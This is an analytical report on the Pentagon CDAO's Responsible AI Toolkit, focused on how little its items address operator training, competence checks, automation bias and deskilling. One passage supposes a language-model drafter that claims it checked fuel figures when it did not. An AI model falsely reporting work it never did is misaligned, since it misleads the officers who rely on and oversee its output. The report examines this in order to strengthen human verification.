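On November 30, 2023, about two weeks after the toolkit came out, contractors interested in working with the CDAO could try DAGR's categories in a workshop. The slides, the Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2023), describe four imaginary projects: screening job applicants, recognizing hostile forces in war zones, identifying risk factors for health insurers, and answering questions about veterans' benefits. Groups had 15 minutes to discuss societal, political, economic or sustainability issues, and were to consider technical and operational issues "as time permits". With so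 little time, a group working on the recognition of hostile forces could have finished without discussing what happens when a soldier believes a false identification. The organizers may have assumed that contractors would think of technical and operational issues without help.

If the team does include operator error, it can score that risk with the same arithmetic. "Officer approves a bad route without checking" might score 12 at first and 4 after training. But evaluators get the 4 by judging the probability again, and DAGR's steps don't require them to test any officers first. Answering the assessment stage's question about benchmarks would provide that evidence, if the team applies the question to this risk.

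Adding risk scores also fails to capture how failures combine. A convoy takes a bad road only if the planner recommends it and the officer approves it. If the planner gets one route in ten wrong and officers approve half of the wrong ones, one convoy in twenty takes a bad road. Getting officers to approve only a quarter of the wrong routes would halve that rate, as would halving the planner's error rate. In DAGR, the planner's mistake would probably count as a technological risk and the officer's as an operational one, and evaluators add up those categories separately. Neither sum would show that the two failure rates multiply, or that money spent on officers might improve safety as much as money spent on the model. A team could avoid this problem by scoring the whole accident as a single risk, as the longer statement of concern does.

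DAGR also has an order of priority, which the CDAO calls the DISARM hierarchy: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. Teams should deal with data first, on the grounds that they cannot adequately reduce risks at the later levels while the earlier ones remain. Operators have no level of their own, though a team could place them under accountability or model operation. The reasoning works well for bias, because an officer cannot remove bias from a model by being careful. It works less well for her role as a safeguard. She matters most when the map data is wrong despite everyone's efforts, so a team should not wait until the data is in order to think about her role.

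The CDAO acknowledged that different people need different guidance on risk. It suggested that a future edition might include a profile for operational commanders and decision makers that covers the risks they must evaluate themselves and leaves the technical detail to others. This profile could include the risk that operators accept bad output, which a commander is better placed to judge than a data scientist.

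### The tools

Many items in the SHIELD assessment link to the CDAO's *RAI Tools List*, a separate list of tools that can help a team carry out those items. The first version has about 70 tools, most of them open-source products already in common use. The list presents them as examples and doesn't endorse any of them. Military staff still need the usual approval before installing one. The CDAO expected to replace many of the tools with ones that the Department would build or buy.

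Users can search the list by ethical principle, project stage, role and discipline. Brooks divides responsible-AI tools in general into five types, which give a fair idea of the range:

| Type | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or software-based | Assess bias, reliability and safety | Bias detection, explainability tools, test software |
| Documentation | Trace data sources, limitations, risks and mitigations | Data cards, model cards, harms analyses |
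| Frameworks and checklists | Prompt people to assess risks and ethical questions | Lists of common failures, impact assessments, user research and design tools |
| Knowledge sharing | Collect information and lessons in one place | Repositories of use cases |
| Executive dashboards | Show compliance, status and risk | Performance metrics, progress tracking |

Brooks describes these tools as support for developers, responsible-AI practitioners and senior leaders. Operators are not on that list, and only the user research and design tools start from the people who will use the system. Some of the others could still help the convoy officer. A model card describes what a model is for and where it performs badly, but it would need rewriting for her, as DIU's worksheets would. Explainability tools might show her why the planner recommends the northern road, if the designers put the explanation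 on her screen instead of giving it only to the engineers.

The dashboards were still unfinished in August 2024, when Brooks listed further work on them among the CDAO's plans. The CDAO also planned versions of the toolkit for purchasing and for generative AI. It had already developed a version for NATO, according to Johnson and Hanna.

### The generative AI version

Generative AI needed its own rules because staff could use it for almost anything, from summarizing reports to writing code. In August 2023, the Deputy Secretary of Defense set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI systems, especially large language models, according to the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). Pentagon leaders issued interim guidance on the risks while the task force was working. A spokesperson confirmed that the task force would provide more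 detailed guidance, according to DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI*.

The 2024 *Guidelines and Guardrails* report, which the CDAO also calls a memorandum, gives the Department's organizations guidance on addressing generative AI risks before they cause harm. The generative AI version of the toolkit turns that guidance into assessments and tools for project leaders. The CDAO released this version on December 11, 2024, with the announcement *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

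The new version keeps the structure and much of the content of the first, so a team still moves through the stages in order. The CDAO added or modified questions where generative AI raises different concerns, and added 33 tools, bringing the total to about 100. It also added a prescreening guide to help people decide whether generative AI is right for their need. It is easier to decide against AI at prescreening than in the third stage, where the first version raises the question, because by then the team has written its requirements and may be reluctant to abandon them.

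Suppose the brigade now wants its planner to summarize the patrol reports as well as rank the roads. A language model could write a fluent summary that omits the only report of a mined culvert. An officer who reads the summary instead of the reports would no longer see the evidence she used to check the planner. During prescreening, the team can notice this problem before anyone builds the feature, and decide that a plain list of the latest reports would serve her better.

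The CDAO described the new version as a technical resource and said it would soon add the contents to the existing web application. A year earlier, it had promised operational guidance in future versions of the toolkit, but the additions it announced do not include that guidance.

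## How many of the toolkit's items and roles concern operators

The toolkit's effect on a staff officer depends partly on how many of its items concern her. Breaking Defense (2024) described the toolkit as essentially an interactive online checklist that helps program managers and other officials develop AI. This suggests that few of the items concern operators. Counting them would test this.

In this count, an item is an operator item if it or any of its sub-questions concerns the knowledge, behavior, workload, training or decisions of operators or commanders. Each item counts once, however many sub-questions it has. Items about errors or harm in general don't count, even though an officer might cause or catch the error.

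By this rule, about 21 of the 115 numbered items (18 percent) in the generative AI version of the CDAO's toolkit concern operators.

### Where the operator items are

The table covers three stages of the toolkit's first version, to show where operator items tend to appear and how much the result depends on judgment. Ideation and use come from the US Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit*, and assessment comes from the CDAO's outline of that stage. The table omits the integration and deployment stage, which includes user training and would probably raise the operators' share.

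| Stage (first version) | Numbered items | Operator items | Borderline items | Items mainly about data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 21 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Assessment | 13 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Use | 23 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The three operator items in ideation concern the burdens on users and commanders, a description of the system's scope that users can understand, and the degree of human involvement. The two operator items in assessment count only because each has a sub-question about operators. One item is about assessing mitigations, and the ninth of its eleven sub-questions is about measuring user understanding. The other is about bias in general, and the last of its four sub-questions includes automation bias.

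For the use stage, the US Department of Defense toolkit includes items on human error and deskilling (losing a skill because a machine does the task), on keeping user training up to date, and on telling operational users when the system will be retired. The retirement item satisfies the rule but helps operators little. An officer who learns that her convoy planner will be switched off in June knows more about the planner, but this doesn't help her choose a road.

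Only 10 of the toolkit's 57 items for these stages have data as their main subject. Eight of those are in assessment, where they are a majority. Most of the other 47 concern risk, requirements, monitoring, responsibilities and plans for retiring the system.

Data still gets more attention than operators do. Fifteen items mention data and 8 mention operators, including items that do so only in a sub-question. Ten items are wholly or mainly about data, and 2 are wholly or mainly about operators. Those 2 cover the degree of human involvement and the updating of user training.

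### How borderline items change the result

An item is borderline if it is about something an operator might well do or need to know but doesn't specify whose actions or knowledge it covers. Three of the nine borderline items concern misuse or use for a new purpose. The convoy officer would be responsible for such use if she routed ambulances with her planner, but an office would be responsible if it connected the planner to another program. Two items concern stopping a system that doesn't behave as intended, which she or an engineer far away could do. Two concern assigning and overseeing responsibilities.

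The other two items, both in the use stage, are about "incremental training" and "trust and assurance metrics". "Training" could mean courses for officers or, in the AI sense, fitting a model to data, and the item doesn't specify which. The metrics might measure how much officers trust the planner or how well it performs.

The next table shows what happens to the total under different rules.

| Rule | Operator items | Share |
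|---|---|---|
| Only items wholly about operators | 2 of 57 | 4% |
| Only the main wording of each item, ignoring sub-questions | 6 of 57 | 11% |
| The rule used above | 8 of 57 | 14% |
| The same rule, with every borderline item included | 17 of 57 | 30% |
| Every item and sub-question counted separately | 10 of 125 | 8% |

The most generous rule gives more than eight times as many operator items as the strictest, so the exact percentage is unreliable. But operator items are a minority under all five rules. If borderline items raised the generative AI version's total in the same proportion, about 45 of its 115 items (39%) would concern operators.

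No one has established what share of the items should concern operators. A targeting system may need many more questions about operators than a program that sorts spare-parts records overnight. Each item also counts as one, although some take much more work than others. A convoy team could spend weeks arguing over the degree of human involvement but only ten minutes confirming that a data card is up to date.

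A count also doesn't show how demanding an item is or how teams respond to it. One item that set a pass mark for officers would do more for them than twenty prompts to think about training. According to the US Department of Defense, the web application doesn't keep teams' answers, and the only copies are the ones teams save themselves. The CDAO therefore can't check in the application how much teams write about operators.

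### What the gates select

Some items are gates, which the CDAO recommends settling before a project moves to its next stage. The convoy team, for example, should settle the gates in ideation before starting on assessment. According to the US Department of Defense's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, a team that starts using the toolkit halfway through a project can benefit from checking the earlier stages for critical items it has missed.

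Gates give a project points at which to stop and check its work, and they connect it to other reviews, such as the legal review or the one that authorizes software to operate on military networks. A team that has documented its answers at each gate has material ready for those reviewers. Brooks calls the gates "recommended considerations", which doesn't settle whether anyone can hold a project to them.

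In the generative AI version, 31 items (27 percent) are gates. Only one gate, item 2.5.3 on the degree of human involvement, is wholly about the human role. Four others mention people in part of their text: 4.1.2 (development or acquisition), 5.1.3 and 5.1.6 (testing), and 6.4.1 (integration and deployment).

Operator items became gates at about the same rate as other items. Five of the 21 operator items are gates. If the CDAO had chosen gates without regard to subject, about 27 percent of the 21 would be gates, which is between five and six. Only one of the 31 gates is wholly about operators, but few items of any kind are. The shortage of operator items among the gates therefore mostly reflects their shortage in the whole list.

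The choice of gates still matters to a team in a hurry, because the toolkit's first version came with a shortened form, the RAI Toolkit LITE, that contains only the gates. The web application has a filter that also shows only the gates. Brooks described this filter in 2024 as displaying the "most essential" questions. Matthew Johnson, then the Department's chief of responsible AI, used almost the same description in *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (2025) for a feature called the Rapid Deployment Toolkit, which appears to be the gate filter under a new name.

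A convoy team that used only the gates of the generative AI version would skip about 16 of the 21 operator items and 68 of the other 94, which are similar shares. But skipping the operator items may matter more. Engineers who skip an item about data quality will often check the data anyway, because a model built on bad data performs badly in their own tests. They have less reason to check unprompted whether a tired officer reads the patrol reports, because her fatigue doesn't affect the model's test scores. This is a reason to make a larger share of the operator items gates than of the other items.

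Each project mostly decides what settles a gate. In the first version, the Department promised a future tool to ensure accountability for setting up the gates and getting through them. Meanwhile, the convoy team could settle the gate on human involvement with the sentence "A staff officer approves every route," and another team could settle it by describing what the officer has to see before she approves one.

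### Who works on each item

The CDAO also decided who should deal with each item. It attached a RASCI matrix, a table that gives each role on a project one of five kinds of involvement. Brooks defines them, and the convoy planner supplies a fictional example, in which the team has to decide which routes need an officer's approval:

- Responsible: does the work. The program manager drafts the approval rule.
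- Accountable: gives final approval and answers for the decision. A senior official signs the rule.
- Supporting: helps with the work. An interface designer shows how the approval screen would look.
- Consulted: gives input before the decision. Staff officers explain how much time they have on a busy night.
- Informed: hears about progress or the result. The test specialist learns what to test.

The difference between "consulted" and "informed" matters to operators. If the matrix listed the staff officers as "informed" instead of "consulted", they would learn of the rule only when it was too late to object that nobody can examine forty routes in an hour.

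The Department adapted its roles list from the Defense Cyber Workforce Framework, a catalog of jobs in military computing. Brooks's version has 18 roles, counting each member of the development team separately.

| Group | Roles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and commanders | Users and stakeholders; mission commanders | 2 |
| Leadership and program | Senior leader; functional requirements owner; program manager | 3 |
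| Ethics and law | AI ethics and risk specialist; legal, ethical or policy expert | 2 |
| Interface and adoption | One specialist for user experience, design, human-machine teaming and adoption | 1 |
| Development team | Six data jobs (analyst, architect, officer, operations specialist, scientist and steward); an AI engineer; a system architect | 8 |
| Testing and computing | Test and evaluation specialist; IT or cyber expert | 2 |

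Six of the eight jobs on the development team have "data" in the title. Operators share a single entry with all the other stakeholders, so the officer who approves a route and the driver who has to take it are in the same category, although they need to know different things. The list's origin in a catalog of computing jobs probably explains much of this, since the difference between a data architect and a data steward matters more in such a catalog than the difference between a logistics officer and a truck driver.

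The number of titles is a poor measure of influence. One program manager is responsible for most of the items, while operators mainly supply requirements and advise on the interface. The mission commander makes the go/no-go decision for each use of the system, and at that point has more power than all six data specialists. But by then the project team has finished most of its work, and the commander depends on what the team chose to find out.

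The people who work on an item are also not always the people it is about. An item on user training is about the staff officer even if the matrix assigns all the work to the program manager. An item on whether the data represents the place of use is about data, but it may require consulting the staff officer, because she knows which roads flood in March. Operators could therefore have more or less say than the count of items suggests.

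The web application lets people filter the items by role, and the Department intends each team member to see only the items he or she needs. This spares an officer many questions about software, but it could also hide an item about her own training if that item's matrix gave her no role. The CDAO says the matrix helps program managers by showing who can best answer each question, so they don't have to know the whole program or track down experts. It helps less with questions about operators, because their role covers so many kinds of people. A manager who sees "users and stakeholders" beside an item still has to work out which users to call.

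### Whether operators belong in other documents

A defender of the toolkit could accept these figures but deny that they reveal a fault, because a checklist for building AI should focus on development. The armed services already have doctrine, their official guidance on how forces operate, and schools and units that train people to follow it. Software engineers know little about how a brigade runs its night shift, so any rules they wrote for it might be bad or contradict the ones officers already have.

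The Department's division of work supports this view. According to the GAO, the Department's 2022 strategy gives the CDAO a central role in guidance and policy but leaves execution to the military services and other components. The strategy also places warfighter training and tools under separate tenets. The CDAO addressed the generative AI version of the toolkit to project leaders rather than operators, according to its release announcement.

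The checklist is also long already, at 115 items, and adding thirty more about training and procedure might lead teams to rush through all of them. One of the design problems Brooks lists is that existing assessment processes can overwhelm a small team.

The CDAO did not limit the toolkit to development, which weakens the argument that operational guidance belongs only to doctrine and training. The Department describes the assessment as following a system "from intake through use", and use is one of its seven stages. The CDAO also wrote that the toolkit is "not just about engineering" and promised to add operational guidance, so it seems to have considered that guidance part of the toolkit and postponed it.

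The delay was reasonable in 2023, when the first version was labeled a minimum viable product, an early release with just enough in it to be useful. It is harder to defend three years later. The features that Johnson listed in September 2025 were links to other standards, more versions for particular uses, better automation and dashboards, and a content management system, but not operational guidance. In February 2026 the CDAO still called the toolkit a minimum viable product. By August it had dropped that label and renamed the product the AI Assurance Toolkit, but its description of the toolkit does not mention operational guidance either. The description does list end users among the people who can take part in an assessment, along with program managers, developers, buyers and lawyers. If end users can help assess a system, it is difficult to maintain that their side of it belongs in other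 documents.

The Department has since redesignated the CDAO, a change it announced on November 18, 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Even if the toolkit had never included a use stage, dividing the work would create a problem, because the people who write doctrine and run courses need information that only the developers have. The convoy planner's developers may know that it handles mountain roads badly in snow, but the brigade's training officer can't build an exercise around that weakness unless somebody tells him. Leaving the exercise to him is sensible, but the developers then have to share what they know, and a development checklist is the natural place to require this.

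One new item could be enough for such a requirement. For each risk that involves operators, the team would name the manual or course that covers it and the office that keeps that material current. The engineers would not have to write any doctrine, and if neither a manual nor a course existed, the team would find out before fielding the system.

The Department can't safely assume that this information will be passed on unless this is required. In October 2026 the GAO found that the CDAO had difficulty with collaboration and staffing in its responsible-AI work. It recommended that the office define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where the Department's organizations discuss and resolve responsible-AI issues.

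## What the documents ask about operator training and competence

Operator training has its own heading in the toolkit's integration and deployment stage, "Train Users", with three items in the first version. The Department of Defense asks what "processes or training" a project has set up so that end users understand the system's functions, limitations and errors, the procedures for flagging and reporting problems, and how to fix errors. It then tells the team to evaluate whether the training worked and to take further measures "to increase adoption and successful use".

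The list of topics is sensible. A staff officer who learned all of it would know that her convoy planner has weak points and whom to tell when it fails. But a team can answer by repeating the list: "Users attend a two-hour briefing on functions, limitations, errors and reporting." That answer could be true even if nobody at the briefing mentions that the planner handles mountain roads badly in snow. Because of the word "or", a team could also answer by citing processes, such as a manual and a help desk, without training anyone.

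The instruction to evaluate the training doesn't define success, so the team has to choose a definition. Suppose twenty officers take the convoy course. All twenty attend (100 percent), eighteen call it useful (90 percent), and sixteen pass a quiz on the causes of bad routes (80 percent). In an exercise, nine notice that the planner has routed a convoy over a bridge that no longer exists (45 percent). The team could truthfully report any of these figures as the success rate, but only the last measures competence.

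The generative AI version has four items under the same heading, and adds how to write prompts, how to choose input data and how to respond to errors. The operator of a language model partly determines its output through the prompt and input data. If the officer leaves last night's patrol reports out of the input, the summary will omit them however good the model is. The Marine Corps (2024) points out in its guidance on generative AI that the same input can also produce different output on each attempt. A prompt that worked in class may therefore not work on duty. A project could still answer by writing that users receive a prompt guide.

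### Competence in the other stages

Items in other parts of the toolkit also concern what operators know and can do. The table lists their numbers in the toolkit's first version, with fictional examples of answers a project might give.

| Stage | Item | Subject | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 3.1.1 | How the team will measure user understanding | "Users will rate their own understanding from 1 to 5." |
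| Development or acquisition | 4.1.3 | Whether the team and the vendor have budgeted for user training | "Yes, one day at delivery." |
| Development or acquisition | 4.1.5 | Sources of human error, and how to evaluate and improve operator performance | "Haste and fatigue. Supervisors will give feedback." |
| Development or acquisition | 4.1.7 | How the team tracks whether people understand explanations and uncertainty figures correctly | "The user guide defines them." |
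| Testing | 5.1.6 | Whether end users understand how outputs arise and what they mean | "Not applicable." |
| Use | 7.1.2 | Monitoring for human error and deskilling | "Supervisors will report any loss of skill." |
| Use | 7.2.4 | Keeping user training up to date | "We will revise the course as needed." |

The US Department of Defense's instructions for the toolkit's web form mention no score or pass mark. The question in the testing stage begins with "If applicable", so "Not applicable" is a possible answer, though the question probably applies to every system with human operators.

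The question about measuring user understanding comes early enough for the team to plan a test while it can still change the software. In the same item, the Department of Defense asks for benchmarks of success and failure for every requirement and mitigation. If the convoy team lists training as its mitigation for officers approving bad roads, the training needs a benchmark. This is the closest the first version comes to a pass mark for operators. But it applies only if the team has written down the risk and chosen training as the remedy, and even then the benchmark could measure attendance rather than competence, such as 90 percent of officers attending.

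Understanding also differs from performance. An officer may know that old maps mislead the planner and still fail to check the map's date at three in the morning. The item on operator performance is therefore better suited to assessing competence. But it concerns user testing during development, when the testers may be volunteers from another brigade. If they do well, the team learns that the design is usable, but not whether this officer can use it.

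The question about uncertainty figures covers a narrower skill that is easy to overlook, which is understanding what a displayed number means. If the planner displays "80%" beside the northern road, the officer might think the road is 80 percent likely to be open, when the engineers meant that the planner has recent data for 80 percent of it. A team could find this misunderstanding in an afternoon by asking a few officers to explain the number in their own words.

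The Department of Defense lists eleven activities for the project and its vendor to budget for, including user training and testing how people and machines work together. The list is useful because training is easy to cut when a project runs over budget, and a single day of training at delivery doesn't help the officer who takes over the job next year. The military can't leave training to the vendor either. The Mack Institute, part of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, notes in a report on generative AI that vendors mostly handle delivery, in varying ways, while the organization that receives the tools still has to train its people.

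In the generative AI version, the budget item (4.1.2) is a gate, but none of the four items under "Train Users" are. A team that works only through the gates would confirm that it has money for training but skip the items on the training itself.

Once the system is in use, the Department of Defense wants models retrained "sufficiently and frequently enough to remain relevant", and it uses similar wording about updating the system. It wants the officers' training "updated to remain operationally relevant" but doesn't mention frequency. A project could comply by revising its course every year without retraining anyone who took an earlier version. Neither requirement sets an interval, but a team that follows them closely would at least have to think about how often to retrain the model.

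Deskilling is a slower problem. An officer who hasn't planned a route by hand for a year may no longer be able to tell a good route from a bad one, even if she has been trained on the planner. The Department wants procedures for detecting and mitigating this. For example, each officer could plan a route unaided every three months and compare it with the planner's.

### Two answers for a program that drafts staff estimates

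A staff estimate is a document in which one section of a headquarters, such as logistics, assesses how the matters it handles affect a planned operation. Suppose a brigade buys a language model that drafts these estimates from unit reports, and the project team has to describe its user training. Here is a weak answer, with fictional figures:

> All users take a one-hour online course on functions, limitations, prompting, choosing input data, common errors, and how to report, respond to and fix them. So far 96 percent have completed it, and they rated it 4.5 out of 5. Refresher training is available on request.

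This covers all the subjects and even includes an evaluation. An adequate answer might read:

> Before using the drafter for an operation, each officer checks four practice drafts against the unit reports. The drafts contain 12 planted errors of the kinds we found in testing: fuel figures from outdated reports, missing reports, units confused with one another, and statements without a source. She has 30 minutes for each draft, as she would on duty, and passes if she finds at least 10 errors. She then chooses the reports and writes the prompt for a fifth draft, and an experienced logistics officer reviews her choices. The brigade's training officer signs the result. Only officers who have passed get an account. A pass expires after six months, or when the vendor changes the model. The commander may waive these rules in writing for 48 hours.

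The next table compares this answer with the toolkit's own wording.

| Element | In the toolkit | In the adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | General topics, such as limitations and errors | Four kinds of error that the team found in testing |
| Practice on known failures | None required | Twelve planted errors, under the usual time limit |
| Pass mark | The team evaluates whether training was successful | 10 of 12 |
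| Refresher | Training stays "operationally relevant" | Every six months, and after any change of model |
| Use by untrained people | No bar | No account without a pass or a written waiver |

The number of planted errors matters as much as the pass mark. If all the errors are equally hard to spot and finding one doesn't help with the next, an officer who catches 90 percent of errors in the long run has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least 10 of 12, while one who catches 60 percent has about an 8 percent chance. If the team planted only three errors and required two, the weaker officer would pass about 65 percent of the time. Real errors vary in difficulty, so a careful team might also require officers to find every error that would change the estimate's conclusion.

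The adequate answer requires somebody to write practice drafts and replace them before officers start passing them around. An officer who knows a draft contains errors will also read it more suspiciously than she would on an ordinary night, so the test shows whether she can find the errors, not whether she usually would. (Whether training changes how much people rely on a system is a separate question.) Even so, the brigade would learn which officers can recognize the drafter's common errors, which it could not learn from the weak answer.

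The toolkit also contains a parallel to tying the pass to the model. In a note on autonomous weapons, the Department reminds teams that substantial changes to a system's algorithms, mission or operating environment can require a new senior review. The use stage doesn't include a similar reminder that officers may need to qualify again, although the changed system may make different errors from the ones they learned to spot.

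### Whether adoption and competence conflict

In the first version, the instruction to increase adoption immediately follows the instruction to evaluate training. The two aims often support each other. An officer who knows where the drafter fails can use it confidently elsewhere, and a system nobody uses is a waste of money. The phrase "adoption and successful use" also allows for people adopting a system and using it badly.

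The Department had reason to worry about slow adoption. The Mack Institute expects any organization adopting generative AI to face inertia and negative perceptions, and recommends encouraging adoption rather than mandating it. In CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the office's head, Radha Plumb, linked faster use of AI to leaders' and warfighters' trust in the tools, and presented the toolkit as a way to deploy those tools rapidly.

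The aims conflict when a rule that improves one makes the other look worse. If a brigade gives the drafter to all 40 of its staff officers, adoption is 100 percent on the first day, but if it requires them to pass a test first and only 30 pass on the first attempt, adoption is 75 percent. A program manager whose superiors look at that figure has a reason to make the test easier or drop it. An instructor who wants people to use the drafter may also hurry through the lesson on how it fails.

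A team could avoid much of this by reporting how many officers have passed and how many of those use the system. If few have passed, the brigade needs better training or a better interface. If many have passed but few use the drafter, the officers may have found that it doesn't save time, and the team should ask them why they don't use it before trying to persuade them to. The toolkit's wording permits this approach, but it equally permits counting log-ins. A pass mark also becomes harder to introduce once everyone has access. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes such a case, in which the Department made its GenAI.mil platform immediately available to service members.

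### Guidance around the generative AI version

The generative AI version is based on the CDAO's Guidelines and Guardrails memo of July 12, 2024. The Department kept the earlier interim guidance for internal use, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it stressed the role of users, senior leaders and commanders as well as the risks. Two later documents show how parts of the Department combined the memo with rules for their own staff.

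The Marine Corps guidance of December 2024 lists both the memo and the toolkit among its references. It makes users responsible for any AI output they accept and for the products and decisions they make with AI's help, and instructs them to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". It doesn't require that they be trained. A Marine who doesn't know that language models invent sources may check the arithmetic but not the sources, and he would still be responsible for the result.

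The other is the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction for staff who deal with the press and the public. It cites the memo as one basis for having staff verify official information before release. Public affairs staff must understand the benefits and risks of AI and keep up with developments, and their organizations must prioritize funding this education "as available". Staff must also recognize and report repetitive, unusual outputs, which can indicate that someone has compromised the model.

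The instruction is more specific than the toolkit in two ways. It describes a particular failure that staff must recognize, and it makes the director of the Defense Media Activity responsible for adding the rules to the Defense Information School's curriculum. But staff could meet the duty to stay current by reading an occasional article. A short test on picking out suspicious outputs would show whether they could do what the instruction requires.

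Task Force Lima came closer to a rule about untrained users. In its December 2024 summary, the CDAO called it "imperative" that users understand generative AI's capabilities and limitations before deploying it in applications critical to safety or security. The CDAO recommended education and plain-language guidance for users in pilot projects, and a higher baseline of AI literacy across the force. The summary ends with eight next steps on matters such as experiments, purchasing and cybersecurity approval, each assigned to a lead office. One mentions training as a way to reduce the effects of technical shortcomings, but none makes an office responsible for deciding when a user understands enough.

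A 2024 memo from the White House budget office also required adequate training and oversight of AI operators for AI that affects safety or rights, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. This requirement is firmer than a question about training, but someone still has to decide what is adequate. The budget office replaced the memo in 2025. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a separate national security framework that required training guidelines for developing and using AI.

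### Whether each project should set its own standard

No single pass mark would suit every military AI system, and the toolkit already lets projects define thresholds for the gates. The CDAO says the generative AI version supports a "federated approach", in which the Department's organizations keep much of the control. Task Force Lima also found that generative AI's capabilities and limitations were changing rapidly, so a central syllabus written in 2024 would have taught officers to look for errors that later models seldom make.

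These are good reasons for leaving the numbers to each project, but they are less convincing for general-purpose language models, because many projects may use the same model. Officers drafting estimates in ten brigades would face many of the same errors, and ten teams would each have to write a test or go without one. A shared collection of practice drafts would save them work, and the CDAO could replace the drafts whenever the model changed. The Department of Defense has promised guidance on benchmarks and test metrics for "common models and use cases", and tests for operators would fit well in that guidance.

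The argument from expertise also depends on whose expertise is meant. The vendor's engineers know how the drafter fails, but experienced logistics officers know which failures would ruin an operation and how much time there is to find them. The program manager may know neither, and has a deadline that a demanding test could cause them to miss. It would make more sense for the engineers to supply known errors for the test and for the brigade to set the pass mark.

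The toolkit's item on training could follow its item on budgets, which lists activities and leaves the amounts to the project. It could list content, practice on known failures, a pass mark, a refresher interval and a rule for people who haven't passed, and let the project set the values. A team of three people using their own tool could explain in a sentence why they need no test, while a team with 40 officers and a new language model would have to write something closer to the adequate answer.

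## What the documents ask about reliance on AI output

A staff officer who passes a competence test can still, on a busy night, approve a bad route suggested by an AI system. The CDAO raises this problem in the first version of its toolkit, in a question about automation bias listed among the items on data. It asks whether the team has addressed the biases of "designers and operational users" through training or system design, or has "leveraged" them to help the system succeed.

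The question is probably there because of the word "bias". An analyst can find bias in a dataset, such as too few mountain roads, by examining the data. But the map data can't show whether officers approve whatever the planner puts at the top of the list, so the team has to watch people use the planner, or at least a mock-up of it. The question doesn't call for this, and a team could answer it completely by saying that the course covers the subject.

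Leveraging a bias can make a system safer. If officers tend to accept whatever the screen preselects, designers can have the planner preselect "hold the convoy" whenever its map data is old, so that a careless click delays the trucks instead of endangering them. But a team under pressure to increase adoption could also take the option of leveraging a bias as permission to welcome officers' readiness to agree.

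The matching item in the generative AI version is in an appendix and no longer mentions automation bias. The term should have stayed, because a language model's false sentences usually look just like its true ones, whereas a route planner's mistake, such as sending trucks across a lake, is obvious on the map.

### Hallucinations, double-checking and human-like features

The generative AI version does have other items on reliance. The table lists them with two on loss of skill, and with fictional answers.

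| Item | Subject | A possible answer | What the team still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5.2 | Human-like features that could mislead users | "The drafter has no name or face." | Whether officers believe it when it writes that it has checked the figures |
| 3.1.6 | Hallucinations, meaning false content that a model makes up | "The model invents 2 percent of figures." | How many of these figures officers catch |
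| 3.1.8 | Means of double-checking output | "Every figure links to a source." | How often officers open the links |
| 7.1.2 (first version) | Deskilling | "Officers keep their planning manuals." | Whether they can still plan without the software |
| "Stack monitoring" | Who watches for degradation in users' abilities | "The program manager." | What the manager looks at, and how often |

The item on human-like features is new. The CDAO's first version has nothing similar in the ideation stage, when the design is still easy to change. Suppose the brigade's drafting software ends a staff estimate with "I have checked these fuel figures against the latest reports." If a human assistant wrote this, officers would have some reason to trust the figures, because the assistant would be in trouble if it were false. A language model can produce the sentence without having checked anything. To test the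 sentence's effect, the team could give the same faulty draft to two groups of officers, include the sentence for only one group, and compare how many in each accept the draft.

The items on hallucinations and double-checking belong together, because an invented figure does harm only if nobody catches it. If the brigade's drafts contain 500 figures a week and 2 percent of them are invented, ten are false. Checking a figure against its source might take 30 seconds, so checking all 500 would take more than four hours. Officers who don't have four hours will check only some, and unless somebody tells them which ones matter, they may check dates and skip fuel figures. A team can satisfy the item on double-checking by providing links, without deciding which figures officers must check.

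A link is useless for checking a claim if the model invented the source as well. A second language model may repeat the first one's mistake, particularly if both work from the same outdated report. The best check uses evidence that the first model had no part in producing, such as information from a call to the fuel depot.

The Marine Corps rule that users distrust and verify every output goes further than these items, but it doesn't define verification. A Marine who rereads a draft to see whether it sounds right could claim to have verified it. Distrust is an attitude, so nobody can inspect it. The same policy discourages commands from banning generative AI, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, so the Corps expects people to use these tools heavily while distrusting them.

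None of the items in the table concerns officers who reject good output. The toolkit addresses under-reliance mostly through its instruction to increase adoption, but an officer can use a system every day and still ignore its good advice. The items are also little help to a team in a hurry, since none of them is among the five gates that mention people.

### Loss of skill

People can lose skills by relying on AI output, even when they are right to rely on it in every case. The CDAO's first version lists this deskilling in the same item as drift, changes in operational context, error and misuse, all of which projects should monitor continuously.

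The "stack monitoring" question complements this item because the team must choose someone to watch for the decline. (A stack is the layers that make up a system, from hardware to user interface.) That person needs an earlier measurement to compare against. Suppose officers working without the planner choose a passable road in six cases out of ten. Their skill has declined if they managed eight before the planner arrived, and improved if they managed five. The team therefore has to take the first measurement before fielding the system, but the deskilling item doesn't come up until the use stage, when the officers may have had the planner for months.

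Medicine provides some evidence that skill can decline quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The study was observational and the two groups contained different patients, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the periods compared were only three months long.

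The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) reports the CDAO's observation that warfighters often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks. It therefore recommends that test planners consider evaluating the people as well as the system after fielding.

### Whether the linked tools measure attitude or behavior

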